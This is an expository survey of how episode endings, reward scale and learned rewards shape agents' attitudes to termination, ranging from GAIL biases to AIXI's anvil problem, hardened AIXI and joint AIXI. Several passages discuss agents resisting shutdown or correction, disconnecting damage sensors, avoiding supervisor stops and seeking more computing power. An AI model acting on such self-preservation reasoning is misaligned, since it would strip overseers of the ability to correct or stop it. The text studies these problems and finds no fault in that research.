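The zero can also be inaccurate, because the task may continue after the episode ends. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, trained a small racing car that crashes often but can usually back away from the wall and drive on within seconds. Standard methods treat each crash as the end of an episode. Suppose driving on after a recovery is worth 50, the recovery takes 20 steps, and γ is 0.99. Treating the crash as terminal discards the whole 50, although the delay reduces it by only about 9. Honda and colleagues call the other 41 a hidden collision penalty, because it appears nowhere in the reward function. This hidden penalty grows as the car recovers faster. When they counted only the delay and the stated penalty, the car learned to drive substantially faster.

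An operator's emergency stop would also carry a hidden penalty if it ended the episode and the agent's other rewards were positive. The penalty can also be explicit. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied agents that learn from a supervisor who halts them when they behave badly. Each stop ends the run, and the step that caused it earns −1. Every other step earns 0. An agent that avoids stops may still fail at its task. In one simulation, the supervisor stopped a lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground, and an agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground altogether.

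### Agents that learn their reward from examples

An agent that learns its reward from demonstrations can develop the same biases without anyone choosing a reward scale. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network, called the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert rather than the agent. The agent gets a higher reward for actions that look more like the expert's. One common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive. Agents with positive rewards tend to prolong episodes, and agents with negative rewards tend to end them early. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call these tendencies survival bias and termination bias in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*.

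*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows why the positive version can favour a pointless detour. Suppose an expert walks from room one to room two and then to the goal, while the agent goes back to room one once before finishing. A perfect discriminator assigns D = 1/2 to walking from room one to room two, 2/3 to the final step and 0 to going back. Using natural logarithms, the rewards for these actions are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the detour has a return of 2.44 and the expert's direct route only 1.78, because the agent on the detour is rewarded twice for walking from room one to room two.

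The bias can make an agent appear to have learned from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward for every action. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, this constant reward taught the agent to stay upright, and it reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing a demonstration.

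*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tests designed to separate this bias from real learning. The agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps, or enter a third state that ends the episode early. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy is to continue in EarlyTerm+ and stop early in EarlyTerm−. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third did the reverse. All three had demonstrations of the right behaviour, and each would have looked successful if run only on the test that suited its bias.

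Freire and colleagues also tested an algorithm that learns a reward from comparisons between pairs of short clips. Its results ranged from random to expert level across repeated runs. The implementation compared clips of equal length, which all had the same total reward in these tests, so the comparisons contained no information. The agent kept the reward its network started with, which sometimes happened to favour the right choice. Comparing clips in this way does not let people express how good it is for an episode to be over.

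Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to learn a reward for having ended. They add an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end of an episode and never leaves, to both the expert's recordings and the agent's. The discriminator can then learn whether the expert tends to end up there. The return from the last real step *T* becomes

$$G_T = r_T + \gamma\, r_{\text{abs}} + \gamma^2\, r_{\text{abs}} + \dots$$

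where the learned reward for the absorbing state, r_abs, repeats forever.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a learned reward of 0.5 for the absorbing state adds 49.5 to the value of finishing. In tests with a simulated robot arm, an agent trained with 600 human demonstrations and positive rewards, but no absorbing state, failed completely. An agent trained with Kostrikov and colleagues' full method, which included an absorbing state, learned quickly.

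This method can't easily distinguish good endings from bad ones because every ending leads to the same absorbing state. Jena and colleagues tested the method in a room with four doors, where opening any door ends the episode but only the red one counts as success. Their version succeeded in 26% of runs. In another room, where both the goal and a strip of lava end the episode, it succeeded in 76%. Replacing the learned ending with the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative, raised the success rate to 97% in both rooms. Each figure comes from 60 runs by three trained agents.

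Jena and colleagues argue that this "neutral" reward avoids both biases, but their proof assumes a discriminator that already rewards every expert action and penalises every other action. Kostrikov and colleagues had pointed out that the same formula tends to give negative rewards early in training, when the discriminator easily distinguishes an untrained agent from the expert, so agents often learn to finish early. The experiments show that an agent can overcome this bias in small grid worlds, but they don't show that the reward is unbiased throughout training.

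### Why the last potential must be zero

The zero value of an ending also explains why potential-based shaping, which adds a progress bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, must set the potential Φ to zero at terminal states. Grześ gives an example with two terminal goals that break this condition. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with a potential of zero, shaping makes the first goal worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the goal with no reward for any γ above about 0.1.

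Over an episode of N steps, all the potentials cancel except the first and the last:

$$G_{\text{shaped}} = G + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential is the same for every policy, but the final one depends on what the agent does. If the task continued, the next step would subtract that final potential, but no step follows an ending. Setting the final potential to zero removes that dependence. Grześ adds that the original work on shaping had not considered what potential a goal state should have.

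The same reasoning explains the effect of adding a constant to every reward. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding *c* to each reward is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). If the task never ends, this doesn't change which policy is best. If it can end, the potential remains at −c/(1 − γ) in the terminal state and acts as a penalty for finishing. For the warehouse robot, adding 5 with γ = 0.9 is equivalent to a penalty of 50 at the end of the episode. A longer route delays this penalty, and discounting makes it smaller, which is why the robot came to prefer the long route. Subtracting a constant acts as a bonus for finishing, which the robot receives whether the episode ends in the lift shaft or at the shelf.

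### Missing probability as a death state

In ordinary training, a programmer sets the value of a terminal state to zero, and the learner usually goes on to another episode. AIXI's ending is permanent, like a shutdown without a restart or the destruction of the machine. Nobody sets its value, which is zero because of how AIXI adds up expected rewards.

Let *h* be the history so far, *a* the next action, *e* a possible next input, and ν a hypothesis about the world. The semimeasure loss is the probability missing from the hypothesis's predictions:

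$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid ha)$$

If a hypothesis gives a 70% chance of an input with reward 1 and a 20% chance of an input with reward 0, the remaining 10% is its loss. AIXI can't exclude such hypotheses, because no general procedure can identify every program that stops producing output. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 10% as the chance of death, because AIXI's policy responds to the latest input and AIXI can't act again without one.

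Death can also be modelled as a state that the agent can't leave. Theorem 5 of their paper shows that the two models are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected return. They take a world with missing probability and construct a second one by adding an input, death, with a reward of zero. At each step, death has the probability that was missing, and once it occurs it repeats forever. Every policy has the same value in both worlds, because the only new terms in the expected return are probabilities multiplied by zero. In the example above, the expected reward for the next step is 0.7 in both worlds.

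Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly. This is the best support for the view that reward already covers an agent's ending. But the theorem applies only to agents that calculate expected returns, and a policy-gradient network can act without calculating them. It also doesn't explain how a learning agent would arrive at the right probability of ending, which is difficult because the agent has only ever experienced surviving.

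### How a constant can reverse an agent's choice

To separate value from learning, Martin and colleagues consider an agent that already knows the true probabilities in its environment, including its chance of dying. They set aside situations where every action is worth zero. According to Theorem 7, if no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately, because that action is worth zero and some other action is worth more. According to Theorem 8, if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available, because every action that might keep it alive is worth less than zero. Changing the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

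Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, adding the same constant to every reward, or doing both normally leaves the best policy unchanged. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) includes these positive linear transformations among the changes that preserve the best policy. Adding a constant is harmless when every policy collects it at every step, but an agent that has died collects nothing more, so the constant can change which policy is best. Multiplying the rewards is still harmless because the zero reward after death stays zero.

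An example from Wyeth and Hutter makes this concrete. At every step, an agent can take action 1, which safely pays 1, or action 2, which pays 2 but has an even chance of ending the agent before it is paid. The discounts are 1/2 for the first step, 1/4 for the second and so on, and they add up to one. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. With action 2, the agent has a 1/2 chance of receiving the first payment, a 1/4 chance of receiving the second and so on, so the value is

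$$2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot\tfrac{1}{8} + \dots\right) = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The agent prefers the safe action. Now subtract 3 from both payments, so that they become −2 and −1:

| Payments for actions 1 and 2 | Reward per step after the end | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
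| −2 and −1 | 0 | −2 | −1/3 | Risky |
| −2 and −1 | −3 | −2 | −7/3 | Safe |

In the middle row, the agent prefers the risk because dying spares it further losses. In the last row, the ended state also receives the −3, so both values are 3 lower than in the first row and the original preference returns. This requires designers to add an ended state to the model and choose its reward. Kostrikov and colleagues' method similarly gives the ended state a reward, which it learns from demonstrations.

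The preference can change while both payments are still positive. Subtracting 0.6 leaves them at 0.4 and 1.4, which makes the two policies worth 0.4 and about 0.47, so the agent prefers the risk. A large enough payment for action 2 has the same effect. If it originally paid 4, always taking it would be worth 4/3, compared with 1 for the safe policy. Theorem 7 rules out only certain, immediate death, so positive rewards don't guarantee that an agent will avoid risking death.

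Martin and colleagues note that the reward range controls the agent's drive to preserve itself, and suggest that designers might deliberately use it as a safety mechanism. Designers can also change this drive by accident, because rewards of −2 and −1 appear to express the same preferences as rewards of 1 and 2.

### Missing probability as ignorance

All of this assumes that the missing probability is a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter question this in their December 2025 work on general utility functions, saying they know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program that stops producing output may be a poor predictor rather than one that predicts the agent's death.

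One alternative is to ignore the hypotheses that have stopped making predictions and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. In the example, action 2 then gives a reward of 2 at every step with no danger, so always taking it has a value of 2.

Wyeth and Hutter mainly explore a more cautious alternative, which treats the missing probability as complete ignorance about what happens next. The agent considers every way of distributing that probability among the possible continuations and uses the lowest expected return, a calculation known as a Choquet integral. If all rewards are non-negative and a reward of 0 is possible, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, so the result is the same as under the death interpretation. AIXI with rewards between 0 and 1 would therefore behave identically under both interpretations, so its behaviour couldn't show which is right.

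The results differ when the lowest possible reward isn't zero. In the example, the only rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. Wyeth and Hutter note that always taking action 2 is now worth more than 2/3, and their formula gives 4/3. The agent therefore takes the risk, because even the worst continuation it considers possible gives as much reward as the safe action.

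With value calculated this way, adding a constant to every reward again leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Subtracting 3 from both rewards lowers the two values to −2 and −5/3, and the agent still prefers action 2. The result in Theorem 8 also no longer holds. Immediate death now counts as receiving the lowest possible reward forever, and no policy can do worse than that, so negative rewards no longer make death attractive.

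However, the value of an ending now depends on which rewards the agent considers possible. If the list of possible rewards included −10, even though neither action ever gave that reward, always taking action 2 would be worth −6 and the agent would choose the safe action. Designers who use this method therefore need to be careful about the lowest reward on the scale, though they no longer need to worry about where zero lies.

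The Choquet value can also be easier to approximate. If the utility function is never negative and a program can approximate it from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value, then a program can approximate the Choquet value in the same way. This isn't generally possible under the death interpretation when some rewards are negative. This advantage doesn't make the interpretation correct, though, and Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. They call their analysis exploratory and suggest looking for a better-justified way to redistribute the missing probability.

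Whether an agent should treat missing predictions as death or as ignorance depends on why the hypothesis stops making them. If it stops because it correctly describes a robot falling down a lift shaft, an agent that assumes ignorance may badly underestimate the danger. If the hypothesis is only a poor predictor, an agent that assumes death will avoid or seek an ending that was never going to happen.

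## The argument that reward cannot teach an agent that it can end

The theorems about the value of an ending assume that the agent already knows how likely each action is to kill it. A learning agent has to work this out from experience, and it has never experienced its own death. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger (2014) argues that rewards and punishments can't reliably teach this to AIXI or to agents built like it. The essay develops an objection by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky through a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI who proposes one repair after another.

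### The anvil problem

The programs AIXI uses as hypotheses may contain a detailed model of a warehouse, but the model can't include AIXI itself, because no program can simulate an uncomputable agent. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of limited length *l* and running time *t*. These programs can't simulate AIXItl either, because it takes roughly t × 2^l steps to choose one action, far more than any of them is allowed.

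AIXI's rule for choosing actions adds to the problem because it assumes that AIXI will pick the best available action at every later step, whatever happens to its hardware. Yudkowsky concluded that AIXI and AIXItl would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens", where the head is the computer that runs the agent. The remark gave the Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem* its name. Some of the agent's hypotheses predict a reward after the anvil lands, and to the agent, testing them looks no more dangerous than any other experiment.

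Bensinger suggests that an agent that has only ever seen a laboratory would probably expect to keep seeing it after the anvil fell. If it had noticed grit on its camera lens, it might expect smashing the camera to clear the view.

Xia first proposes giving the agent more information about itself. A scanner could report the state of every transistor in AIXItl, so that AIXItl could learn how its hardware relates to its surroundings. Bensinger replies that AIXItl could predict the scanner's readings perfectly and still assume that its next action will be based on intact memories. Watching other agents die wouldn't solve the problem either. People who see others die conclude that they will die too, because they consider themselves the same kind of thing. AIXI can predict what happens to other agents, but it has no hypothesis in which it is one of them.

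Bensinger overstates one point, since some of AIXI's programs do stop producing output, as Cole Wyeth notes in a comment on the essay. AIXI's mathematics already treats this as zero reward forever, so the argument has to show that AIXI would give such programs too little weight. The argument also still applies to damage, which can change how an agent chooses without stopping its inputs.

### Teaching danger by punishment

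Xia doesn't think the agent needs to understand death as long as it avoids dying. A trainer could lower the reward a little as AIXI starts to lift the anvil, or raise it as AIXI moves away from a volcano. Bensinger answers that some dangers give no warning. Trainers can keep a laboratory robot away from cliffs by punishing it whenever it goes near one, but a robot that rescues climbers has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement destroys it before anyone can punish the mistake.

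Xia replies that AIXI is extremely good at extending patterns, so if it was punished when it approached each of eight deadly things, it should recognise the ninth. Bensinger accepts that AIXI would find the pattern, but doubts that the pattern is the right one.

The trainers punish what they think is deadly, and they may be wrong. Suppose a cleaning fluid slowly corrodes the warehouse robot's memory chips and the trainers don't know it. A robot that predicts its trainers perfectly will correctly expect no punishment for spilling the fluid on itself. Better prediction doesn't help, because the robot is predicting the punishment rather than the damage.

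Small, passing punishments also fail to convey a permanent loss. The robot learns from them that the open lift shaft is unpleasant, but a good reasoner will put up with something unpleasant to test a promising hypothesis. Suppose the robot expects its future rewards to be worth 100, and approaching the shaft has reduced its reward by at most 5. It thinks there is a 10% chance that something at the bottom is worth an extra 60. If it assumes that its other rewards will continue as before, it values jumping at 100 − 5 + 6 = 101, so it jumps. If it knew that the fall had a 90% chance of destroying it, it would value jumping at only 11.

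Xia then proposes punishments that grow so steeply near the edge that the agent expects an infinite one beyond it. But if rewards have no limit, a hypothesis with a tiny probability can dominate every decision if it predicts a large enough gain or loss. A very large but finite punishment avoids this. According to Bensinger's dialogue, it would need to be about as large as the total reward the agent could still earn, which is 100 for the robot. Fear of such a punishment might govern everything the agent does. The trainers would also have to convince the agent, an excellent predictor, that a punishment was coming when it wasn't.

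Punishments protect an agent less as it better understands where they come from. AIXI can notice that a trainer's hand moves towards the punishment button just before each punishment, and infer that it will not be punished when nobody is there. If it then approaches the cliff unsupervised, the lack of punishment will confirm this.

An automatic sensor could remove this last difficulty, because it would go wherever the robot goes. In the comments on Bensinger's essay, a reader called Peterdjones points out that pain does this for people and protects most of them well enough. But a sensor detects only the dangers its designers thought of, so it doesn't help with the corrosive fluid. The robot also doesn't learn from the sensor that it would get no more rewards after a fall.

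### Building death into the hypotheses

Since training can mislead the agent, Xia turns to changing what the agent can believe. The simplest proposal uses AIXI's horizon, the step after which it stops counting rewards. Xia treats reaching the horizon as equivalent to death. Bensinger replies that the programmer fixes the horizon in advance, while accidents can happen at any time. If the horizon is step 1,000 and the anvil falls at step 50, AIXI still expects 950 more steps of reward.

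Xia next suggests deleting every hypothesis in which good rewards continue after the agent sees clear signs of imminent death. Deleting hypotheses that predict high rewards after a particular step would be easy, but nobody can write down every sequence of camera images that might come just before a fatal accident.

A stranger proposal is to start the agent in a simulated hell, so that it believes terrible experiences came before its body existed and will return if its body is destroyed. Bensinger doubts that a false belief this important would affect only the agent's behaviour around anvils. If the belief frightened the agent too much to test it, the agent would probably fear other things too. If the agent did investigate, it might find out that its designers had put it in a simulation, and go back to thinking the anvil was safe.

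The most serious repair adds a DEATH symbol, 2, to the 0s and 1s that AIXI's programs normally write. The symbol alone changes nothing, because a program could write a 2 and then more 0s and 1s. Xia therefore deletes every program that writes anything else after a 2. Programs that halt would serve the same purpose. The DEATH symbol closely resembles the death input that Martin and colleagues later used in their proof. Bensinger accepts that the symbol is easy to define but objects that AIXI would almost never expect it to appear.

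### Does an ending need a longer program?

The objection depends on how AIXI weighs its hypotheses. Take a program of length ℓ that reproduces everything the agent has seen and then continues in the same way. A second program does the same until the anvil falls, then halts. If the instruction to halt adds *k* bits, and these are the only two hypotheses, the probability of an ending is

$$P(\text{end}) = \frac{2^{-(\ell+k)}}{2^{-\ell} + 2^{-(\ell+k)}} = \frac{1}{2^k + 1}$$

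If the program that predicts death is seven bits longer, its probability is 1/129, or about 0.8%. If it is twenty bits longer, its probability is about one in a million. The two programs make the same predictions until the anvil falls, so no earlier observation can change these odds. Bensinger argues that for any program that predicts death, some shorter program fits the same history and predicts that experience will continue.

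Xia offers the counterexample of an agent whose rewards have been 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4. A good predictor should then expect 2, followed perhaps by an endless run of zeros. Xia argues that an agent that expects zero reward forever is afraid enough for practical purposes, at least if its other rewards are positive. Bensinger replies that the agent's history before it reaches a cliff will be messy, unlike this neat countdown, and that every run of zeros and every punishment in it will have ended. Bensinger compares the agent to someone who has been burned and cut in odd ways all morning while trying to make toast. This person might expect another injury, but wouldn't conclude that the universe will end at the next attempt.

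A low probability of death isn't enough to make the agent drop the anvil, though. If its future is worth 100, a 0.8% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of about 0.8, so the agent would need to expect a larger gain from the experiment. If it has no particular reason to expect one, even this small risk is enough to deter it. With twenty extra bits, the expected loss is about 0.0001, and a slight expected gain would outweigh it. The argument shows that AIXI could be reckless, but not that it will destroy itself.

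The argument also depends on whether predicting an ending takes extra bits. A commenter called Cyan disagrees with Bensinger and thinks that predicting survival takes the extra bits. A robot with long experience of a warehouse should favour a program that models gravity, cameras and cables, because that program explains much of what the robot has seen. This program predicts that a fall down the shaft will break a camera's cable and stop its signal. To predict that this robot's signal will survive the fall, the program would need an exception for one particular cable, which would make it longer.

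Another commenter, itaibn0, answered that every program AIXI considers must already treat the robot specially, because the program has to pick out the part of the world that supplies AIXI's inputs. Cyan replied that the robot can learn where its inputs come from, and that this is very different from believing its hardware is exempt from physics.

The argument depends heavily on what a program does when the cable it has been reading no longer exists. The program might search for the signal forever and output nothing, which would count as death without any instruction to halt. It might also output zeros, or read whatever now occupies the same place and output nonsense. Which of these takes the fewest bits depends on how the program represents the world and on the universal computer that defines program length. Bensinger's argument works when the ending is simply added to an existing program,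 but it doesn't establish that every accurate model of an ending is longer than its rivals. Cyan's reply also leaves open whether AIXI would give the accurate model most of the weight.

### Is this a problem only for AIXI?

Several critics think the anvil problem has little to do with how AIXI models itself. Any agent that learns by trial and error is in danger if some errors are irreversible, since it can't learn from a mistake that destroys it. The commenter V_V notes that people survive in such environments through inborn knowledge and teaching, and suspects that something similar could work for AIXI. Cyan similarly notes that such mistakes would often have maimed or killed children if their parents hadn't watched them.

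Bensinger agrees that a better picture of itself wouldn't keep an agent safe without plenty of representative experience. But while a newborn that has never seen anything dangerous makes mistakes because it lacks data, Bensinger thinks AIXI also makes mistakes because of the hypotheses it starts with, which more data may not correct. An adult who has seen accidents happen to other people can generalise to an unfamiliar danger, and Bensinger doubts that AIXI could do so however long its trainers guarded it.

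Bensinger concedes that the criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a concept of death but eventually acquired one. Children do eventually acquire the concept, so the comparison with them doesn't by itself refute the argument. Their success also doesn't show that AIXI's kind of hypothesis is the obstacle, because children have inborn fears and adults who tell them about death, while the AIXI in Bensinger's dialogue starts with neither. Both sides can accept that reward alone won't prevent a first fatal mistake that nobody foresaw. They disagree about whether the agent needs better prior knowledge or a different kind of hypothesis.

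### Worlds that contain the agent

Bensinger, building on an earlier essay, *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014), proposes a different kind of hypothesis with two parts. One part describes a world that follows simple laws and contains the agent's hardware. The other, called a bridge hypothesis, links physical states of that hardware to what the agent experiences.

For the warehouse robot, the first part would include the shelves, the lift shaft and the robot, and the second might be the rule that the robot sees whatever signal travels along a certain cable. If the robot falls and the cable breaks, the rule yields no more observations, though parcels keep arriving in the warehouse. The ending needs no special symbol, because the cable breaks under the same physical laws as a dropped crate. If the robot has seen another robot's cable snap, it has evidence about its own cable.

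AIXI has a kind of bridge between its experience and the world, but the bridge is fixed, because AIXI always identifies its experience with a program's output. It can consider many programs, but it can't form hypotheses about which physical object in a program's world its experience depends on. Bensinger wants the agent to learn this connection from evidence and revise it when necessary. The agent would look for the simplest world in which its data would be likely to arise, whereas AIXI looks for the simplest program that would output the data.

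Critics doubt that bridge hypotheses add as much as Bensinger hopes. Bensinger argues in the comments that a program that halts describes the end of everything, not a world that continues without AIXI. Cyan replies that AIXI's programs can model an entire universe, including states of the world without the agent. Bensinger's description fits programs that halt, but a program can also keep simulating the warehouse after the cable breaks and never produce another input. The commenter laofmoonster asks what would make one end of the bridge the agent's self. AIXI can already learn that a magnifying glass turns its view upside down, and a bridge hypothesis might be just another filter of this kind.

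Bensinger calls the proposal informal, and it has no formula for weighing worlds and bridges together. Xia objects that it might have worse flaws than AIXI, and that nobody can see them until somebody works out the mathematics. Bensinger finds this worry reasonable but thinks a better method probably exists, since people don't routinely drop anvils on their own heads. Later researchers have tried to supply the mathematics. In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Vanessa Kosoy discusses infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory developed with Alexander Appel about how an agent can reason about a world it is part of. The Alignment Forum's page mentions a more modest approach, a careful redefinition of how AIXI handles actions it didn't choose, which might solve the anvil problem in practice.

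With a bridge hypothesis, the robot would learn only that its inputs can end. If its goal is still to maximise reward, it will know that the warehouse goes on without it, but nothing that happens there afterwards will count towards that goal. Bensinger also cites Steve Omohundro's argument that an agent with realistic beliefs and almost any goal has a reason to avoid being destroyed, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. The same reasoning applies to a permanent shutdown, so teaching an agent to avoid the anvil could also give it a reason to avoid being switched off.

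## The argument that reward and experience can teach self-protection

Marcus Hutter has never accepted that AIXI would drop an anvil on its own head. According to Cole Wyeth, who works with Hutter on the theory of AIXI, Hutter replies that people have historically believed in immaterial souls and still mostly avoided injury. If people can protect themselves while being wrong about what they are, perhaps an agent can too, and it might not need the hypotheses about its own hardware that Bensinger wants to give it.

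### Does pain do the work?

The obvious objection is that people feel pain, so even someone who expected the soul to outlive the body pulled a burning hand out of the fire. Belief in heaven could even make death attractive. Wyeth answers that AIXI has no equivalent of heaven, because it counts the end of its inputs as zero reward forever. A damage sensor can also serve the same purpose as pain. The robot can learn to avoid the sensor's signal first and work out the cause later, so designers don't need to explain to it what its body is.

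People who feel no pain show how much it protects everyone else. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes some who run on broken legs or jump off roofs to impress their friends. Members of one family, who feel pain only briefly, break bones and get scars but avoid the worst injuries. Researchers once built gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure, to warn patients whose leprosy or diabetes had deadened their nerves. The patients ignored the warnings. When the researchers added electric shocks, some patients switched the system off before doing something dangerous, then switched it on again.

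These patients knew they had bodies, so an accurate belief about oneself isn't enough for self-protection. That helps Hutter's side. But the patients also found a way to avoid the punishment, and a robot that can disconnect its damage sensor might do the same.

Wyeth thinks adding something like pain is wise, but expects that a sufficiently intelligent and single-minded agent that understood what damage does could protect itself without it. The patients are poor evidence against this, because they accepted a large future loss for a small convenience, which AIXI would not knowingly do. The harder problem is how AIXI could come to understand damage to itself when none of its hypotheses contains it.

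### When the body does something else

Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about this for some time before they noticed that they were using slightly different definitions of AIXI. The standard formula determines what AIXI does after any history it could have produced itself, but not what it does after an action it would not have chosen. Such an action can occur if something interferes with its hardware.

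The natural extension is for the agent to accept the odd action as part of the past and carry on as well as possible. Wyeth compares this to taking over the controller after watching a friend play a video game badly. The friend's mistakes are not evidence about the rules of the game. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates the danger with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits and makes the robot misbehave.

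Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for closing a valve in a radioactive room, -10 for dropping a tool there, and 2 for working in the corridor. Radiation makes it drop the tool half the time, so entering the room yields an average reward of 0. Ordinary AIXI predicts the consequences of its actions but not the actions themselves, which it plans. Because it plans to close the valve, it expects a reward of 10 from entering the room, and after every failure it goes back in with the same plan.

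Wyeth and Hutter's alternative, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI, ignores the record of what its body did. It keeps only its inputs and works out, from the first step onwards, what AIXI would have chosen:

$$a^*_t = \pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1 e_1 \dots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

Here each *e* is an input the agent really received, and π_AIXI is AIXI's policy, which breaks ties by a fixed rule. Hardened AIXI then acts as AIXI would if these recomputed choices had been its real past actions.

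The robot's history now contains a choice to close the valve followed by a camera image of a falling tool. Its hypotheses about the world have to account for that image, and one in which radiation interferes between the choice and the arm does so well. After enough failures, the robot values the room at about 0 and stays in the corridor. AIXI can learn about the interference in this form because the interference is now part of the environment.

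### From harmless tampering to the anvil

Wyeth calls such interference action corruption, and suggests that engineers could use it to teach an agent about its hardware. Before giving the warehouse robot powerful arms, the engineers would let it learn about the outside world, and would themselves tamper with its computer in small, reversible ways. They might warm one circuit board so that the gripper opens, or disturb another so that the robot turns left when it chose right. Given the physics the robot already knows, the simplest explanation is that events inside the computer change what its body does. The robot can use the same physics to predict that an anvil would crush the computer, so it should expect its actions to be permanently corrupted, possibly with zero reward forever.

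The robot doesn't need to be very sure that the fall would end all its future rewards. In the earlier lift-shaft example, it valued jumping at 101 and staying at 100, so it would stay if it thought the chance of this was more than about 1%.

Tampering can also teach the robot about dangers its trainers have missed, such as the corrosive cleaning fluid. A robot that has learned how damaged chips affect its arms, and knows some chemistry, could work out for itself that the fluid is dangerous.

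Wyeth expects the robot to believe that its choices control its body except when something interferes, not that the box makes all its choices while it only watches. While the hardware works, the recomputed choices predict the arm's movements perfectly. Predicting the movements from the circuits is very difficult, because no program among AIXI's hypotheses can simulate AIXI. The robot would be wrong about what it is, like the people in Hutter's reply, but its belief would still guide it well.

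### What the equivalence theorem establishes

Wyeth proves that hardened AIXI handles action corruption as well as ordinary AIXI would if the corruption were one of the rules of its environment. Let μ be the real environment, and let the corruption function *f* give the probability that the body takes action *a′* when the agent has chosen *a*. Write *f*∘π for a policy π whose actions pass through this corruption, and μ_f for an environment that corrupts the actions it receives in the same way. For every sequence of inputs,

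$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu^{f \circ \pi_{\text{hard}}}(a'_{1:t}, e_{1:t}) = (\mu_f)^{\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}(a^*_{1:t}, e_{1:t})$$

The left side is the probability that hardened AIXI, with a corrupted body in the real environment, receives those inputs. The sum covers everything its body might have done. The right side is the probability that ordinary AIXI, with a perfect body, receives them in μ_f. In the radioactive room, both sides equal one half for the image of a falling tool. Since rewards are part of the inputs, the two agents also have the same expected return.

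The proof mostly rearranges terms. The inputs determine the recomputed choices, so the probabilities of corruption can move from the agent's side of the calculation to the environment's. If a program can compute the corruption, μ_f is also among the hypotheses AIXI considers. But the theorem doesn't establish how quickly AIXI will learn that it is in μ_f, or that it will learn this before it finds an anvil. That part of the argument is informal and makes three assumptions:

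- **Supervised early training.** Engineers have to protect the robot until it has learned enough, and their tampering has to resemble the real dangers closely enough for the lesson to carry over.
- **A good approximation of AIXI.** A real machine would only approximate AIXI's choices, and recomputing all of them multiplies the running time by roughly the number of steps so far. If extra computing power improves the approximation, the machine might mistake its own earlier, poorer choices for corrupted ones. It might then seek more computing power to prevent corruption. Wyeth raises this possibility but has not been able to prove that it would happen.
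- **Visible actions.** Hardened AIXI never consults a log of its actions, so it can detect corruption only through its inputs. If a fault changes a message that the robot sends and never sees again, the robot may have nothing to explain.

Wyeth concedes that ordinary AIXI might eventually destroy itself and that hardened AIXI doesn't solve every problem of being part of the world. Still, the argument shows that an agent can have evidence about damage to itself even if none of its hypotheses includes the agent. But a robot that learns to avoid corruption may also learn to avoid correction, because an engineer who overrides its choices to fix a mistake is also corrupting its actions.

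### Joint AIXI

Hardened AIXI still treats itself as outside the world. A more direct approach is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its inputs. Wyeth and Hutter analyse one such agent, joint AIXI, in their work on embeddedness failures. AIXI's programs are given the agent's actions and predict its inputs, whereas joint AIXI's programs predict a single sequence in which actions and inputs alternate. Joint AIXI therefore treats its own actions as evidence. If the robot turns left, programs that predicted a left turn gain weight, and so do their other predictions about the world.

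Joint AIXI's choices are too complex for any of these programs to reproduce, so the usual learning guarantees don't apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. In their test environment, which is about as simple as possible, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward.

They prove that, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the reward will copy the action. The combined probability it assigns to all the rewards so far falls towards zero. For example, a predictor that always gave each copy a 99% chance would assign a thousand correct copies a combined probability of about 0.00004. For ordinary AIXI, the combined probability never falls below some fixed positive level, whatever the actions.

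No program can generate the sequences that defeat joint AIXI, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one itself. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that the agent would fail in practice.

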